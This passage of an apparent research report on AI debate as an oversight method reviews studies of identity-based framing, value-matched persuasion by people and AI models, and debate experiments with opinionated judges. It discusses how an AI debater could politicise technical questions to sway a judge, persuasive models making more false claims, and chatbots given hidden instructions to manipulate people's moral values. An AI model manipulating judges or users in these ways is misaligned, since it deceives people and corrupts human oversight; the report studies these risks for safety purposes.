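*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) argues that teenage sex and parental authority cannot fully explain why the HPV vaccine became political, because the hepatitis B vaccine raised the same issues without causing such trouble. Hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted and also causes cancer, in the liver. Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for everyone, and states across the country began requiring it for school. In the years when state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds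 had been vaccinated against hepatitis B.

Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to the way each vaccine reached the public. State legislatures normally leave the list of school vaccinations to public health boards, whose work attracts little attention from interest groups. Parents then hear about a new vaccine from a paediatrician they chose and trust. The hepatitis B vaccine followed this route, but the HPV vaccine did not. Merck first sought fast-track approval, which regulators could grant only for women because only women were known to face a serious enough risk. As a result, the vaccine was introduced as an injection for girls against a sexually transmitted infection, and *The Village Voice* called it "The Slut Shot".

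Merck then paid for a national campaign to make vaccination compulsory. The company worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Organisations on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as legislatures did not make vaccination compulsory. Some critics say Merck hurried because it wanted to dominate the market before a rival vaccine arrived. Many people first encountered the vaccine in news reports of a fight between familiar political enemies. Dozens of states considered compulsory vaccination in the following years, and all but one rejected it.

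If Kahan and Landrum are right, the HPV vaccine became political because of cues about who supported and opposed it, not because of the evidence about it. A debater can easily mention such cues.

The hepatitis B vaccine shows that compulsory vaccination against a sexually transmitted virus need not start a culture war, but this one comparison can't show which difference between it and the HPV vaccine mattered. Merck limited its HPV vaccine to girls, went to the legislatures and hired a partisan ally, all within a short time, so nobody can say what would have happened if it had done only one of these things. The vaccines were also introduced in different years, and the news media had changed in between. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, which makes it easier to discuss without embarrassment.

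The patients' ages also complicate the comparison between the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines. Kahan and Landrum describe both as adolescent vaccines, but according to an earlier page from the Cultural Cognition Project, the states' hepatitis B programmes followed a recommendation to immunise infants. To the extent that parents were thinking about babies, the hepatitis B vaccine raised no question about their daughters' sexual behaviour, and the two cases are less alike than they seem.

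Other evidence makes the explanation more plausible than the two cases alone do. The HPV experiment showed that changing only the advocates could change how much people disagreed. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* also cites an experiment by Gollust and colleagues (2010), in which information about political conflict weakened people's usual confidence in public health experts. *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) also compares countries. The French are bitterly divided over genetically modified food, which Americans eat without noticing. Nuclear power is a source of pride in France, but public fear crippled the industry in the United States in the 1980s. Since the physical risks are much the same in both countries, the facts alone cannot determine which questions become political.

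All these histories played out over months or years of news coverage, though, and a debater has only one sitting.

### Attaching a meaning to Zika

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause babies to be born with abnormally small heads. In the spring of 2016 it was a new worry for Americans, and polls had found no meaningful differences in opinion by ideology or religion. But some campaigners had begun to blame its spread on illegal immigration, and others on climate change. Kahan and colleagues call such material "culturally antagonistic memes", meaning inflammatory arguments that one group uses to stigmatise another. They wanted to know whether such memes could turn an ordinary health risk into a political one.

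They gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories. All three contained the same accurate information about the virus and the same official advice on sex and pregnancy, and one added little else. In the climate version, a fictional group called Save our Planet warned that rising temperatures would bring the mosquitoes north. In the immigration version, another fictional group, Protect America's Borders, warned that infected migrants would bring the disease with them, and the story added Zika to a list of harms that included crime and the cost of welfare. Participants then rated how dangerous Zika was to people in the United States and how much they worried that it would reach their own area. The table combines the two answers into one score, measured in standard deviations.

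| News story | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | More worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health only | −0.20 | +0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.45 |
| Climate change | −0.49 | +0.25 | Egalitarian communitarians, by 0.74 |
| Immigration | +0.16 | −0.05 | Hierarchical individualists, by 0.21 |

A single news story could therefore reverse which group was more worried. The experiment also compared a congenial frame with no frame, a comparison that was inconclusive in the geoengineering experiment. Hierarchical individualists were 0.36 standard deviations more worried after the immigration story than after the plain one, but egalitarian communitarians were exactly as worried after the climate story as after the plain one. Uncongenial frames had more consistent effects. The climate story lowered hierarchical individualists' concern by 0.29 standard deviations,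 and the immigration story lowered egalitarian communitarians' concern by 0.30. So a debater who wanted a judge to dismiss a danger might do better to present it as a favorite cause of people the judge dislikes than to praise the judge's own side.

The groups differed by 0.45 even after the plain story, so Zika was not completely neutral to begin with. Kahan and colleagues had allowed for this. Individualists and communitarians often disagree about what government should do for public health, and the plain story was largely about official advice. The experiment shows that a story can redirect a mild disagreement, but it is weaker evidence that a story can create one.

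Ordinary inference may also explain some of the effect, since both political stories gave a reason to expect more Zika in the United States. Someone who believes that many people cross the border illegally has reason to find the immigration story alarming, while someone who doubts that the climate is changing has no reason to fear that mosquitoes will move north. This could explain why concern rose in one case. It does not so easily explain why concern fell below the level that the plain story produced, because all three stories contained the same medical facts. Readers would have to have distrusted those facts because of the political claim that accompanied them.

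### From worry to belief

A debate judge must decide which answer is true, so what people believed about Zika matters more here than how much they worried. Kahan and colleagues tested participants on 16 statements about the disease. Those who had read either political story scored on average 0.12 standard deviations lower than those who had read the plain one. The researchers also looked at false statements that seem to make Zika more frightening, such as the claim that Europe was having an outbreak. Among people with average science comprehension scores, a story that made fear of Zika politically congenial raised the chance of accepting this claim by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5. Among people who scored one standard deviation above average, the increase was 27 points.

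Kahan and colleagues conclude that people with better reasoning skills used them to defend what their group would want to believe. If so, choosing more capable judges would make an AI debate more vulnerable to identity framing. But the experiment gives their conclusion too little support, because allowing the effect of the stories to vary with science comprehension raised the share of variation that the model explained only from 31% to 32%. The average participant's factual beliefs also hardly moved, which is discouraging for a debater hoping to win by identity framing.

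The stories had no effect on which anti-Zika policies people supported. Most participants already supported strong measures, so there was little room for change. Kahan and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might eventually polarise people on policy too. That is a reasonable conjecture about news coverage, where people may see the same theme for months, but it is of little use to a debater who speaks only once.

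### Party cues as a rival explanation

A simpler account of the Zika results is that readers reacted to each story according to which political side they thought it came from. Many political scientists think voters save effort this way. The classic demonstration is Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), in which people judged welfare policies far more by which party they believed supported them than by what the policies would do.

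Kahan and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that this explains their results. First, people who take shortcuts should be those who find analysis difficult, but beliefs were most distorted among those with the best scientific reasoning. Second, the researchers could not reproduce the full pattern when they replaced the two worldview scales with a measure of left–right politics. The second reason is less persuasive than it sounds, because the left–right measure missed the effect of the climate story but still showed a clear effect of the immigration story.

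The difference matters to a debater because a party cue is so easy to use. If the label is enough, a debater can just mention who supports an answer, without building a story around it. But this only works if somebody has taken a position. Parties have positions on welfare, and a voter who trusts a party can sensibly use its endorsement to judge whether a policy suits the voter's interests. No party has a position on how many times a battery can be recharged, so a debater would have to invent an endorsement or find a politician's stray remark.

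### Nanotechnology, and a division that did not last

The Zika stories were written to provoke people, but in an earlier experiment ordinary information seems to have been enough to do so. For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006 about nanotechnology, which involves manipulating matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In some polls at the time, 80% of people had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 participants read only a short neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials, new medical treatments and cheaper energy, and another on possible harms to health, the environment and privacy.

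The better-informed group divided by values. Egalitarian communitarians tended to conclude that nanotechnology was risky, and individualists that it was not. If information simply enlightened people, the group should have come to agree more. Nobody had told participants which side people like them should take, but the two paragraphs mentioned pollution, surveillance and commercial products, and readers may have recognised an old argument about industry. The final version of the study was published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

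*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a second experiment, with about 1,600 people, that added advocates with recognisable values. When the advocates swapped their usual positions, the groups changed sides, each taking the view of nanotechnology normally found in the other. Over the HPV vaccine, the groups had only converged. This may be because people knew even less about nanotechnology than about the vaccine and had to rely more on the speaker. If so, a debater's choice of voice would matter most on obscure questions, where a judge also most needs a debate's help. But the HPV and nanotechnology experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

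The researchers expected these divisions to spread beyond the laboratory. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, their colleague John Gastil predicted that as the technology became better known, opinion might split as it had over nuclear power and climate change. Roughly a decade later, the paper on Zika listed nanotechnology among the risks that no sizeable group of Americans was upset about. Something that briefly divides people in a survey can apparently fail to affect public opinion. This is reassuring about public debate but much less so about AI debate, where the effect only has to last the few minutes between the judge reading the arguments and giving a verdict.

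### Which technical questions a debater could politicise

These experiments suggest that a debater could most easily politicise a question when the judge has no settled view of it and one of the answers can be believably linked to a quarrel the judge already cares about. Zika met both conditions, because it was new and because travel spreads infections, which made the connection with immigration plausible. Many dry questions can be linked to political ones in the same way. A debater could go from how fast a car battery wears out to whether governments should force people to buy electric cars, or from how long a herbicide stays in the soil to whether officials should tell farmers what to spray. Either connection would take only one sentence and would not require saying anything false.

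Some questions already have plenty of identity meaning before a debate begins, such as the claims about COVID-19 that researchers have used in AI debates with opinionated judges.

A subject that could be linked to a political conflict may still not become divisive if people of all outlooks already feel the same way about it. Kahan and colleagues expect firm and widely shared feelings to protect a subject from this kind of rhetoric. Medical X-rays are a possible example, since they involve radiation, large institutions and official assurances of safety, but cause no political conflict in the United States. A debater could try to connect them with distrust of experts, but people's long experience of uneventful dental X-rays would make this harder.

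Questions are probably hardest to politicise when nobody is in danger and no policy follows from the answer, such as whether a proof contains a gap, which of two programs runs faster, or in which decade a scribe copied a manuscript. The experiments on HPV, Zika and nanotechnology all concerned risks to health or the environment, where one answer implies that somebody is to blame or that the government should act, and Cohen's studies asked about policies directly. None of them tested a question without such implications. On that kind of question, a debater would have little to work with except its own voice, which had a modest effect even when readers took the speaker for a human expert.

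The form of a debate may also make a question harder to politicise as the debate goes on. Debaters are supposed to follow a disagreement down to a point that the judge can check, and that point is often duller than the original question. For example, it is easier to connect the freedom of farmers with a valley's falling groundwater than with whether someone misread the gauge on one of the forty wells.

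## Trials of value-matched messages written by people and by AI

A value-matched message supports a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. A debater that uses words on the judge's values has fewer left for its evidence, so whether the tactic is worthwhile depends on how much more persuasive such a message is than a plain argument. Researchers have tested value-matched messages on political questions, first written by people and then by AI. Most of the gains were small. In the largest trial of AI persuaders, models told to appeal to people's moral values shifted opinion less than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

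### Moral reframing by people

The best-known kind of value-matched message is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the moral values of the people who oppose it. *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) reported six studies of it. The studies drew on earlier research showing that American liberals tend to put more weight on care and equality, and conservatives on group loyalty, respect for authority and purity, according to a Stanford University news article (2015).

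People rarely reframe arguments on their own, even when offered a cash prize. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to conservative values. Some participants, both liberal and conservative, attacked the morals of the people they were asked to persuade.

Reframed arguments did better when the researchers supplied them. In one experiment, conservatives read passages in favour of legalising same-sex marriage, and the one that persuaded them described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic" Americans. In the other experiments, on universal health care, military spending and making English the official language, arguments fitted to the other side's values were typically more effective.

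The patriotic passage, though, gives a new reason to support same-sex marriage as well as presenting it in a friendlier way. Whether to support a policy depends partly on one's values, so a conservative who cares about patriotism can sensibly give the argument some weight. But patriotism has no bearing on a factual question, such as whether the water table fell by three metres in the groundwater example. A debater who used moral vocabulary there would have to rely entirely on the judge's wish to agree with like-minded people, and the policy experiments do not show how much of the effect came from that wish.

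Such effects are also small on average. Across 76 experiments on Americans' attitudes to climate change, interventions of all kinds moved opinion by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, and neither the kind of intervention nor the participants' party made a significant difference. One reason may be that messages often target the wrong values. In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Messages matched to each person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change and related outcomes. A debater who knew only how a judge votes could easily pick a value that the judge ranks fairly low.

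One way around this problem is to ask people what they value. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports a field experiment in which canvassers talked with people about abortion and matched their arguments to each person's values. The approach could persuade people even on abortion, but some of the effect may have come from the canvassers listening to the answers. Debaters in most AI debates have no such conversation with the judge.

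### Affirming people's values first

In the groundwater example, a debater praised hard work and self-reliance before giving the well readings. This technique, self-affirmation, is based on the idea that people resist threatening information less when they feel secure about their own worth. In a typical experiment, participants spend a few minutes writing about a value important to them and then read something unwelcome. Cohen, Aronson and Steele reported in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000) that self-affirmation made people more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment.

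Later work on politics was much less encouraging. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) brought together experiments by several research teams, which used different self-affirmation exercises and measured different outcomes, including factual beliefs, policy attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories. The teams consistently found little effect. A debater's opening compliment to the judge's community is a weaker treatment than any of these exercises, because the judge only has to read it.

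### Facts against moral appeals

The most informative trial of AI persuasion compared moral reframing directly with other approaches. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

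For each conversation, they randomly gave the model one of eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the model was to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people |
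| Moral reframing | Connect the position with the audience's core moral values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Use any or none of the above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible |

Models moved opinion by an average of 8.34 points with the basic instruction and 10.60 points, or 27% more, with the information strategy. No other strategy beat the basic instruction by more than 1.37 points, including norms, which resembles using a congenial source. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

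To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. Strategies that led models to make more of these claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight strategies to compare, the true value could plausibly be almost anywhere between zero and one. The relationship is more believable because it also appeared when the researchers changed the model or its training. Other tests on newer models suggest that it has exceptions, since instructions to use information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less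 so.

This result counts against moral reframing as a substitute for evidence, but less clearly against identity-affirming framing, which leaves the evidence unchanged. The strategies in this trial changed the content of the conversation, so a model appealing to moral values may have given fewer facts. If it had given the same facts and added a sentence about the listener's values, the result might have been different. When the rules limit the length of its statements, an AI debater has to choose between adding that sentence and adding another fact, and the trial suggests that it should usually add the fact.

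The moral reframing instruction was to use the audience's core moral values, but no participant filled in a questionnaire about them, so the models had to guess the values, ask about them, or infer them from what the person said. Models with accurate information about those values might have done better.

### Persuasive models made more false claims

The information that persuaded people was often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly.

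The evidence suggests that falsehoods did not make these conversations more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make information up, the share of its claims that were false rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole trial, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Models seem to have made more mistakes because they made more claims. Listeners heard no opponent challenge these claims, and they apparently believed false ones about as readily as true ones.

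Another part of the trial resembles debate training because it rewarded whatever persuaded people. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method increased persuasion by 2.32 points when applied to two open models. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

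For some participants, the predicting model also had personal information, including their ideology and party. It could have favoured replies that appealed to a person's political identity, but the gain from personal information was never more than 1 point. This is some evidence against the worry that rewarding a system for persuasion will soon lead it to use identity appeals as its best tactic. But the method could only select from replies the persuading model had already written. Debate training changes the debater over many games, and could lead it to write replies that would never have appeared among those 12 or 20 candidates.

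### How much personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising messages, which means adapting them to what is known or inferred about one recipient. In the first experiment, they put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. In the second, they also trained models on conversations that included this material and nine further facts, such as age, education, ideology and trust in AI. The third method used personal information to choose between replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). This is about as much as a model would gain from one or two more factual claims, at 0.30 points per claim.

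Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much stronger effect. They had 900 Americans debate propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each against either another person or GPT-4. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which took about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details astutely to make its arguments more convincing.

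People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person. When the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, the personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents who received personal data did no better than those who did not.

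Those figures compare GPT-4 with people. The effect of the personal data is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), according to Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026). The article had originally reported a significant difference (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an advantage.

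The two trials may therefore not disagree. The interval in the correction is wide enough to include both a tiny benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured and a very large one. If the benefit in live debates really was larger, the design of the experiments suggests some reasons. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Apart from personal data, it also had little way to learn about the participants, who were defending a side they had not chosen. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, people gave their own views, so a model without personal data could learn most of what it needed within a turn or two, which left less for the data to add.

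The trials' different measures of persuasion also make the contrast look sharper. In a simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues, the 81% increase in odds over a human opponent became a difference of about a third of a point on a five-point scale, which is easier to compare with 0.43 points out of 100. Participants who debated anyone other than the personalised GPT-4 tended to end up more convinced of the side they had been told to defend. Part of GPT-4's success was therefore in stopping people from persuading themselves, which a debater doesn't need to do when the judge has argued for neither side.

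It's hard to tell from the transcripts what the personal data changed. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge with or without the data, and that its style was very similar in both conditions on every measure they used. If GPT-4 used people's identities, it did so more in its choice of arguments than in its tone.

### Earlier microtargeting and newer trials

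Before these trials, studies of AI microtargeting, in which a model writes a separate message for each kind of recipient, had given mixed results. According to the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were no more effective when it tailored them to up to nine personal attributes than when it wrote one good message for everybody. Another early experiment, described in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), came close to testing the effect of a congenial source. A model argued in the role of a supporter of one party or another, and its messages worked equally well whether or not the role matched the reader's politics.

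Most of the successful trials used psychological data. Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, and Simchon and colleagues found a slight advantage for political advertisements rewritten to suit readers' personalities. This might mean that personality is a better guide than party to what persuades someone, but there were too few studies to be sure. Even at the end of 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study among those it reviewed that explicitly used personalisation.

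A message tailored to the wrong person can do worse than one tailored to nobody. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals written for the recipient's demographic group, for a different group and for people in general. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that asking whether personalisation works is not very useful, since a persuader with personal data can always ignore it and so should never do worse than one without it. That would be true of a perfect persuader, but a debater that misreads the judge risks losing votes it would have won with a plain argument.

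*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also gives reason for doubt. It reports a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion by AI barely changed people's politics. This result is more relevant to elections than to debates, because a debate judge has agreed to read both sides closely, while people going about their lives can ignore a chatbot's political remarks.

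### Whether models can work out what a listener values

A debater that doesn't know the judge's values has to discover them before it can match them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with a game. A persuader had to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affected three outcomes. Proposals on AI policy, for example, could raise or lower safety, the speed of development and public trust. The listener liked some outcomes, disliked others and didn't know all the proposals' effects. The persuader knew every effect and could choose which to reveal.

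The game was designed so that the persuader had to be selective. A listener who learned nothing would stay with a proposal the persuader did not want, and one who learned everything would switch to another unwanted proposal. The persuader could win only by revealing two particular facts and withholding those that would spoil their effect. The choice of facts depended on the listener's values and existing knowledge.

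In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions honestly and chose whatever best fitted its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, won 65% of games when it was told those values and what the listener knew, but only 6%, no better than chance, when it had to find this out. People won 22% of games when they were told this information and 29% when they had to ask for it. They asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts. The model tended to reveal information without first learning what the listener valued.

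This weakness mattered far less with human listeners. In the second experiment, people played the listener with assigned values, and o3 won 51% of games even when it could not see those values, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half the games, many because the listener's first choice did not fit their assigned values, so the 51% figure is based on only 43 games. A third experiment measured changes in people's real beliefs. o3 again did better than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it had information about the listener. The researchers conclude that o3 persuades people well without planning around their mental states, perhaps through rhetoric that works on almost anyone.

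The sharp difference in the first experiment suggests that an AI debater that starts with a description of the judge may match its arguments to the judge's values quite skilfully, while a debater without that description may not try to get it. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than o3, so o3's failure to ask the right questions is weak evidence about what they would do. Moore and colleagues' game also rewarded withholding facts, whereas in a debate the opponent has a strong incentive to supply them. Where debaters may choose which answer to defend, a model with information about the judge's views has the simpler option of taking the judge's side.

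Ordinary arguments online offer a hint that speakers can pick up a listener's values during a conversation. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. They used a language model to label the values each person expressed. The odds of success were about 32% lower when the mismatch between the two people's values over the whole conversation was one standard deviation larger. The mismatch in their first exchange did not predict success.

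That pattern would appear if good persuaders gradually adopted their listener's terms, but it could also be a result of agreement. The measure covered everything both people wrote, including the listener's later replies, and someone who is coming round to another person's opinion will probably start to talk like them. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave shared values more chance to appear. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh describe their results as observational, and found no sign that successful commenters strayed further than others from the values they usually expressed.

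Language models have one habit that resembles prior affirmation. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), three older models replied to posts from the same forum. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the post's writer, often with the phrase in the paper's title, although nobody had told the models to do so. Expressions of trust were among the rarest features of the human replies that had changed someone's mind. In 83% of comparisons, paid raters thought the AI reply more likely than a successful human one to change the writer's opinion, but they were guessing how somebody else would react. An AI debater may well open with polite reassurance by default, but the study is not good evidence that doing so persuades anyone.

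### Changing the listener's values

A debater might also try to change the judge's values instead of matching them. Conversations with AI can apparently change people's values somewhat, even by accident. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on other people's real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Afterwards, people who had talked with a model put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the others did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

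The effects of deliberate attempts last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot posing as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" discussed an immoral act with participants for five minutes. It had hidden instructions to make people who judged the act mildly judge it more harshly, and people who judged it harshly judge it more mildly. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the changes were still present two weeks later, and participants found the manipulative chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one that had only chatted with them. Participants therefore had no obvious way to notice the manipulation.

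Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to shift people's general approach to moral questions. They built one model that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences, and had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. People became more inclined to reason as their model did. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences right after the discussions, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their earlier conclusions. A second study found that the change also affected how people evaluated public policies.

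These effects are larger than almost any that matching achieved, but it's unclear whether a debater could use them to win verdicts. The debater would have to change the judge's values and then rely on the new values to change how the judge reads the evidence. The cultural cognition experiments compared people who had held different outlooks for years, and none tested whether someone nudged towards a new outlook a few minutes earlier would judge evidence as its long-standing adherents do. The debater would also need to spend most of a short debate on moral conversation with no visible connection to the question.

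### Opinions on policy and verdicts on fact

Nearly all of these trials asked people what they thought should happen. Salvi and colleagues deliberately avoided questions that depend on evidence, which are the kind AI debate is meant for. Their working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), explains that they wanted topics on which anyone could quickly think of reasons for both sides. They therefore rejected the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because answering it requires data and research.

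It is also hard to predict how the results would change on factual questions. Values are a proper reason for choosing a policy but not for believing a measurement, so value-matching could lose much of its force. On the other hand, people usually know what they think about school uniforms, whereas on an obscure technical question they may have no opinion to protect and little knowledge with which to resist a cue. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It had 407 people make decisions in an invented scenario they knew nothing about, with help from an AI assistant that either did or did not tailor its message to their interests and background. They were more inclined to be persuaded by the AI than by an expert, even when it had no information about them. The cues that affected how persuaded they were had no detectable effect on how much they relied on its advice. If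 debate verdicts behave like those decisions, a frame could make a debater's case feel more convincing without winning it the vote.

The trials also differ from AI debate in format. Only Salvi and colleagues staged anything like a debate, and they measured the opinions of the AI's opponents rather than those of a judge hearing both sides. In the other trials of persuasion, a single AI argued for one position, which is more like consultancy. Most debate judges also read finished statements, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message from the same model. Their figures may therefore overstate the effect of any strategy, including moral reframing, in a written debate.

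Separating the effect of framing from that of evidence requires an AI that gives everyone the same facts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) did this with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen ranking of companies as investments. The AI always had the same evidence and presented its arguments in the same order, but for half the participants it adapted the framing and emphasis to their demographic and value profile. With 240 participants, such a design can reliably detect only effects of roughly a third of a standard deviation or more, about twice the shift that the geoengineering story produced among hierarchical individualists. A version for AI debate would need many more people, a question with a known answer and a second AI arguing against the first.

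## AI debate experiments with judges who hold prior beliefs

Several AI debate experiments have recruited judges with contested or mistaken beliefs, told the debaters about the judge, or given one side a rhetorical advantage. None changed the identity meaning of the evidence while keeping the evidence the same. They still give the best indication of how far cultural cognition research might carry over to debates, and a direct test could borrow most of its methods from them.

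### Judges divided over COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject that had already divided Americans. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

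In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true. They spoke for three rounds, citing web pages of varying reliability, and the judge could question them after each round. In consultancy, a single copy defended an answer, which was correct in half of the sessions. Judges answered before and after each session, and the table shows how many of their answers were correct.

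| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.2).

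The comparison between the two formats is weaker than it appears. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore have come from having more careful and practiced judges. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is less affected by this problem because it was measured in the same judges before and after a debate.

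It's also unclear how much these judges' identities were at stake. Sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream ones at the start, which would be surprising if their general outlook had decided their answers. But the two groups could have been wrong about different claims. Some claims were politically charged, including one about the drug hydroxychloroquine, while someone who distrusts vaccines has no obvious stake in others, such as whether ferrets spread the virus differently from humans or whether men produce more antibodies than women.

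The consultancy sessions provide some evidence about resistance, because the consultant often contradicted the judge. When the judge was wrong and the consultant right, 72% of sceptical judges and 78% of mainstream judges switched to the correct answer. When the judge was right and the consultant wrong, 39% of sceptical judges and 61% of mainstream judges gave up the correct answer. These figures are rough, since each comes from 40 to 76 sessions. But they do not suggest that sceptics clung to their errors, as identity-protective cognition would predict if the corrections had threatened them. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead, perhaps because they had more trust in a speaker who cited scientific sources.

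Strong opinions seemed to make judges harder to correct. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with initial confidence below 40 out of 100, but only 33% of those above 70. This would matter for identity framing if a debater could make a judge confident early on, though confidence has many sources besides group loyalty.

### Mistaken beliefs without a group behind them

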